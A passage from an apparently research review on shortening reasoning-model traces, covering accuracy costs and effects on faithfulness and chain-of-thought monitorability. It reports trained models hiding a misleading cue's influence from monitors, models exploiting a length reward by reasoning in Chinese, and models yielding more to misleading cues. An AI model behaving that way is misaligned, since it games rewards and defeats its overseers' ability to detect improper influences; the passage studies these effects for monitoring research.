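Lorup also compared training with stopping the original model early. Every 2,048 tokens, a program made the model give an answer without ending its reasoning. On the hardest problems, 54 per cent of the reasoning came after the model had settled on its final answer. Removing that part would not lower accuracy, but a program cannot detect in advance whether an answer is final. Stopping as soon as three successive answers agreed lowered accuracy by 9.2 points. Concise-9B used 31 per cent fewer tokens on these problems, and its accuracy stayed within two points of the original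 model's at the 32,000-token limit.

The evidence has limits. It rests mainly on one model, and each training round ran only once.

### When shortening costs little

Shortening is most likely to preserve accuracy when the starting model is wordy and can usually solve the problems it will face. Wordiness matters because a model trained on its own short answers can learn only from those it already writes. Olmo-3-7B-Think averaged 9,800 tokens per answer on Lorup's smaller set, against 16,000 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the same recipe shortened Olmo's answers by only 1 to 4 per cent.

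Across several methods, shortening reasoning tends to reduce accuracy more on difficult benchmarks. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares four published models that other teams had trained to reason more briefly, all built from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. On the two benchmarks where the original model scored lowest, at 52.4 and 39.4 per cent, all four lost accuracy, by 0.1 to 4.5 points. On two where it scored about 90 per cent, the results were mixed, and the DLER model gained more than a point on each. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty for every reasoning step also reduced accuracy most on difficult benchmarks such as AIME.

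Training can exempt hard problems from length limits. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a method called Toggle, which sets a token budget for each problem based on the lengths of the model's correct answers. Toggle enforces the budget only on problems that the model solves often enough, and it regularly switches to phases with no budget. Moonshot added these phases because models trained under rigid budgets often failed to use extra tokens when they later had them. Toggle shortened the output of the company's K2 Thinking model by 25 to 30 per cent with a negligible effect on performance.

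The duration of training also matters. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers, whether right or wrong. At first the answers got shorter and accuracy held up, but the model's behaviour drifted as training continued. A developer should therefore compare checkpoints from several stages of training on hard problems, using the finished system's token limit and number of votes.

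## What shorter reasoning leaves out

Developers read reasoning traces, and run monitoring programs on them, to learn how a model reached a decision and whether something improper influenced it. A model trained to write less could keep its accuracy and still leave out this information.

### Which parts of the trace became shorter

Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces from five of their models, on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Each sentence counted as describing the problem, developing a solution, checking earlier work or giving the final answer. On AIME 2025, the two middle parts had these mean lengths in tokens:

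| Part of the trace | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Shortest 8 of 24 | Added length avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 6,500 | 8,300 | 6,600 | 94.4 |
| Checking | 1,900 | 3,100 | 2,300 | 66.7 |

The opening and closing parts stayed within 10 per cent of their length before reinforcement learning. The filter removed 2,500 tokens from the two middle parts, the solution and the checking, and about two thirds of those tokens came from the solution. Checking made up 27 per cent of the middle parts after GRPO and 26 per cent with the filter, so the filter shortened both by similar proportions. Shrivastava and colleagues think the lost solution text consisted of digressions and unpromising attempts, but token counts can't confirm this.

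One example of repetition comes from an AIME problem in which six points lie on a line, a seventh lies off it, and the model has to find the area of a triangle. The GRPO model computed the area six times and got 468 each time. The model trained with the token-efficiency filter computed it once and got the same result.

The GRPO model repeatedly multiplied the same base by the same height, which added nothing. Between these repetitions, it also checked its positions for the points against the distances in the problem and derived one coordinate a second time. Either check could have exposed an earlier mistake, and they look useless only because the model hadn't made one.

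### Most checks change nothing, but some correct errors

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often further reasoning changes an answer. They located every candidate answer in traces from eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90 per cent of the passages between consecutive candidates left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 per cent. Stopping the reasoning soon after a plausible answer appeared saved 24.5 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 per cent.

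In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 85 to 95 per cent of checks of intermediate results merely confirmed the earlier result. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps, from 314 traces, that appeared to be empty continuation, and the model's answer did not change during any of them. Because that result covers only steps already classed as empty, it does not show that checks in general have no effect.

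Checks in the middle of the reasoning can be more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on each other. Reasoning models checked a partial result about 19 times per trace and a finished answer about six times. When a mid-reasoning check led to an explicit correction, 64 per cent of the original steps were right, compared with 84 per cent of their replacements. Steps that the models remarked on approvingly were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for steps that drew a negative remark. Shortening the reasoning might remove these remarks, which a reader could use to find weak points in an argument.

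GPT-4o's "checking" label covers both useful corrections and idle confirmations. The 800 tokens that the filter removed could therefore be mostly of either kind.

Even a check that doesn't change the answer can be useful as training material. Kang's team fine-tuned two models on correct traces cut off after a set number of candidate answers, from one to six. Every version of the training set had the same number of tokens. Training on traces with six candidates instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points, 3.75 of which came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that longer traces expose a model to more ways of solving the same problem. Their models learned by imitating another model's traces, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with a length filter.

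### What faithfulness and monitorability measure

A trace is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Nobody can observe that process directly, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and has to guess what the first model will answer for a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *a* is the share of correct guesses, the score is

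$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in correct guesses that an explanation achieves. If the explanation raises correct guesses from 60 to 70 per cent, it achieves 10 of the 40 points available, an NSG of 25 per cent. Mayne and colleagues measured scores from 11 to 37 per cent for 18 models. They mainly tested explanations written for users, but reached the same conclusion for reasoning traces.

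*Monitorability* is whether a reader of the trace can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as an outside influence on its answer. To test this, a researcher adds a cue to the question, for example a user's political opinion, and compares the answers with and without it. A monitor, usually another model, then reads only the trace and judges whether the cue affected the answer.

The scoring has to allow for cued answers that the model would have given without the cue. Suppose a model gives the cued answer 60 per cent of the time with the cue and 20 per cent without it. The cue accounts for at least 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds of the cued answers. A monitor that flags half of the cued answers gets a detection rate of 0.5 divided by two thirds, or 0.75. The final score is this rate multiplied by the geometric mean of two others, which measure how often the monitor correctly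 does not flag an answer with the cue and without it. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.675.

### Three ways of shortening the reasoning

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both properties in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem, under three kinds of length pressure:

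- ThinkPrune cuts answers off at a fixed token limit, here 3,000 or 4,000 tokens.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested the trained models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group-relative length reward favours answers that are shorter than the others sampled for the same problem.

The group-relative reward starts from

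$$\lambda_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer earns 1 plus a fixed multiple of $\lambda_i$. A wrong answer earns nothing for being short but loses reward for being long. In a group with answers of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is +0.5, 0 and −0.5.

Counting L1's three targets separately, there are 15 combinations of model and length pressure. Three predictor models then guessed answers on seven tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes or predicting a person's income. The NSG scores, in per cent, were:

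| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 29.8 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0 | 29.6 | 38.5 |
| Group-relative reward | 23.0 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| L1, target 512 | 24.6 | 30.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 24.3 | 26.4 | 21.3 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 26.4 | 25.3 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness was significantly lower in 11 of the 15 cases. However, the group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 per cent and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8 to 33.1 per cent. That gain may be real, since it is about as large as the smallest significant loss, but the same reward lowered the other two models' scores by about nine points. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42 per cent and Olmo3-7B's by 29 per cent without reducing faithfulness.

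### Less consistent answers

Most of the lost faithfulness came from the answers becoming less consistent. If a model gives different answers to the same question, even a perfect trace can't make each answer predictable. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one. For Olmo3-7B, this ceiling fell from 73.0 to 47.1 per cent under L1 with the longest target. In eight of the 11 cases with a significant loss, the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of it. This estimate assumes that, without other changes, the traces would have scored the same fraction of the ceiling as before.

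Across all 15 cases, changes in faithfulness tracked changes in consistency closely (a correlation of 0.87) and changes in trace length only weakly (0.46).

Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes on the diabetes task for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99 per cent of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it still answered yes in 91 per cent of samples for patients with diabetic levels, but it also did so in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. The traces still gave glucose as the main factor, although the answers no longer followed it reliably. NSG on this task fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. On some other tasks, training made the answers more consistent and the traces more useful.

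The traces also became less informative about changes to the question that altered the model's answer. For these changes, the original traces already made the predictors slightly less accurate than having no trace at all, and the traces produced after training lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 cases. Shorter traces may therefore omit what would have changed the model's answer, which is often what a reader most wants to know.

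It is uncertain how much of the damage comes from shortening, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals but not with a version trained on the same problems without length pressure. Some of the inconsistency could come from the mathematics training. L1 also damaged Olmo3-7B more generally, cutting its MATH-500 accuracy from 92 per cent to between 67 and 71. General damage can't explain every case, though. With the group-relative reward, Qwen3-4B kept its MATH-500 accuracy and lost only two points on a test of general knowledge, yet its faithfulness fell by almost ten points.

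### Whether a monitor still sees the influence

Monitorability held up better. In one test, the models received information about a user's preferences, either in a short summary or in raw material such as emails. The score measured whether the monitor noticed when a model adapted its answer to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70 per cent shorter. A model can reveal this kind of influence in one sentence, which fits in a short trace.

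The second test used 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

How much a trace had shrunk from its original length mattered more than its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

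After training with the shortest target, the cue's influence became harder to detect in two ways. The monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the cue in 40 per cent of the traces that ended in the cued answer, up from 6 per cent before training. Qwen3-4B mentioned the cue only as confirmation of its own clinical argument in 37 per cent of such traces, up from 11 per cent. The monitor's instructions count these mentions as undetected influence. A person who treated any mention of the cue as a warning would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms.

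A model can also become easier to mislead while remaining easy to monitor. Before training, telling Olmo3-7B that doctors most often choose a certain wrong answer raised the chance that it gave that answer by 25 percentage points. After training with the group-relative reward, the increase was 39 points. Training did not make the models more inclined to please users.

### Evidence from other length penalties

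Lewis-Lim and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that reached different conclusions. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning beyond a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. The losses on medical cues under heavy compression fit Kaufmann's prediction, but the results on pleasing users do not. Each earlier study tested only one penalty, so the difference could come from the penalty, the task or the amount of shortening.

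A larger model also lost some monitorability by a different measure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps. A language model then graded the traces from 0 to 4 on two qualities, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines as *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. The geometric mean of the two grades fell as follows:

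| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The decline is modest, at about 8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, but it continued as training went on. A trace can omit a routine step and still reveal an improper influence, so the decline doesn't show that a monitor would miss misbehaviour.

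Anwar and colleagues partly reversed the loss by training the model further. They rewarded a trace if it made the model's output more probable than the other traces for the same problem did, and they limited how much the link between traces and outputs could change. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost score and kept 80 per cent of the token savings, but on AIME it recovered only 24 per cent of the lost score and kept 73 per cent of the savings.

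### Testing the filters themselves

These studies tested rewards and token limits, but not filters that discard long answers. The group-relative reward is the closest case because, like such a filter, it compares an answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same problem. But it favours shorter answers even when every answer is right, which a shortest-k filter with a right-or-wrong reward does not, so its mixed results on three models are only a rough guide to what a filter would do.

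GFPO might do little harm to monitorability. In the medical test, monitorability fell more when answers were shortened further relative to the original model's, and the Phi-4 models trained with GFPO still wrote longer answers on average than Phi-4-reasoning did before reinforcement learning. QLPO and RoRecomp keep mostly short correct answers and long incorrect ones. They cut answers well below their starting length, so they carry more risk. Faithfulness is harder to predict because it depended more on consistency than on length.

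The easiest test would use the Phi-4 models that Shrivastava and colleagues have already trained. Their GRPO model and nine filtered models were trained from the same starting point, on the same problems and for the same number of steps. If the checkpoints still exist, a researcher could measure their faithfulness and monitorability without any new training. Comparing the filtered models with the GRPO model would show the effect of the filters, but not the effect of training without any length pressure, because the GRPO model's reward already penalised very long correct answers.

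A fuller experiment would train one model with plain GRPO, with the group-relative reward, with a shortest-k filter and with QLPO, using several random seeds for each. It should start from a model on which the shortest-k filter has already produced shorter answers than GRPO, such as Phi-4-reasoning. The plain GRPO runs should use a reward with no length term, as the control that Lewis-Lim and colleagues lacked. The researcher would compare checkpoints of the three length-controlled versions at the same average length, and sample each question repeatedly to separate inconsistent answers from uninformative traces. If plain GRPO reduced faithfulness as much as the other methods, the mathematics training would be the likely cause. If only the three length-controlled versions lost faithfulness, and by similar amounts, the cause would more likely be the pressure on length than how a particular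 method selects or rewards answers.
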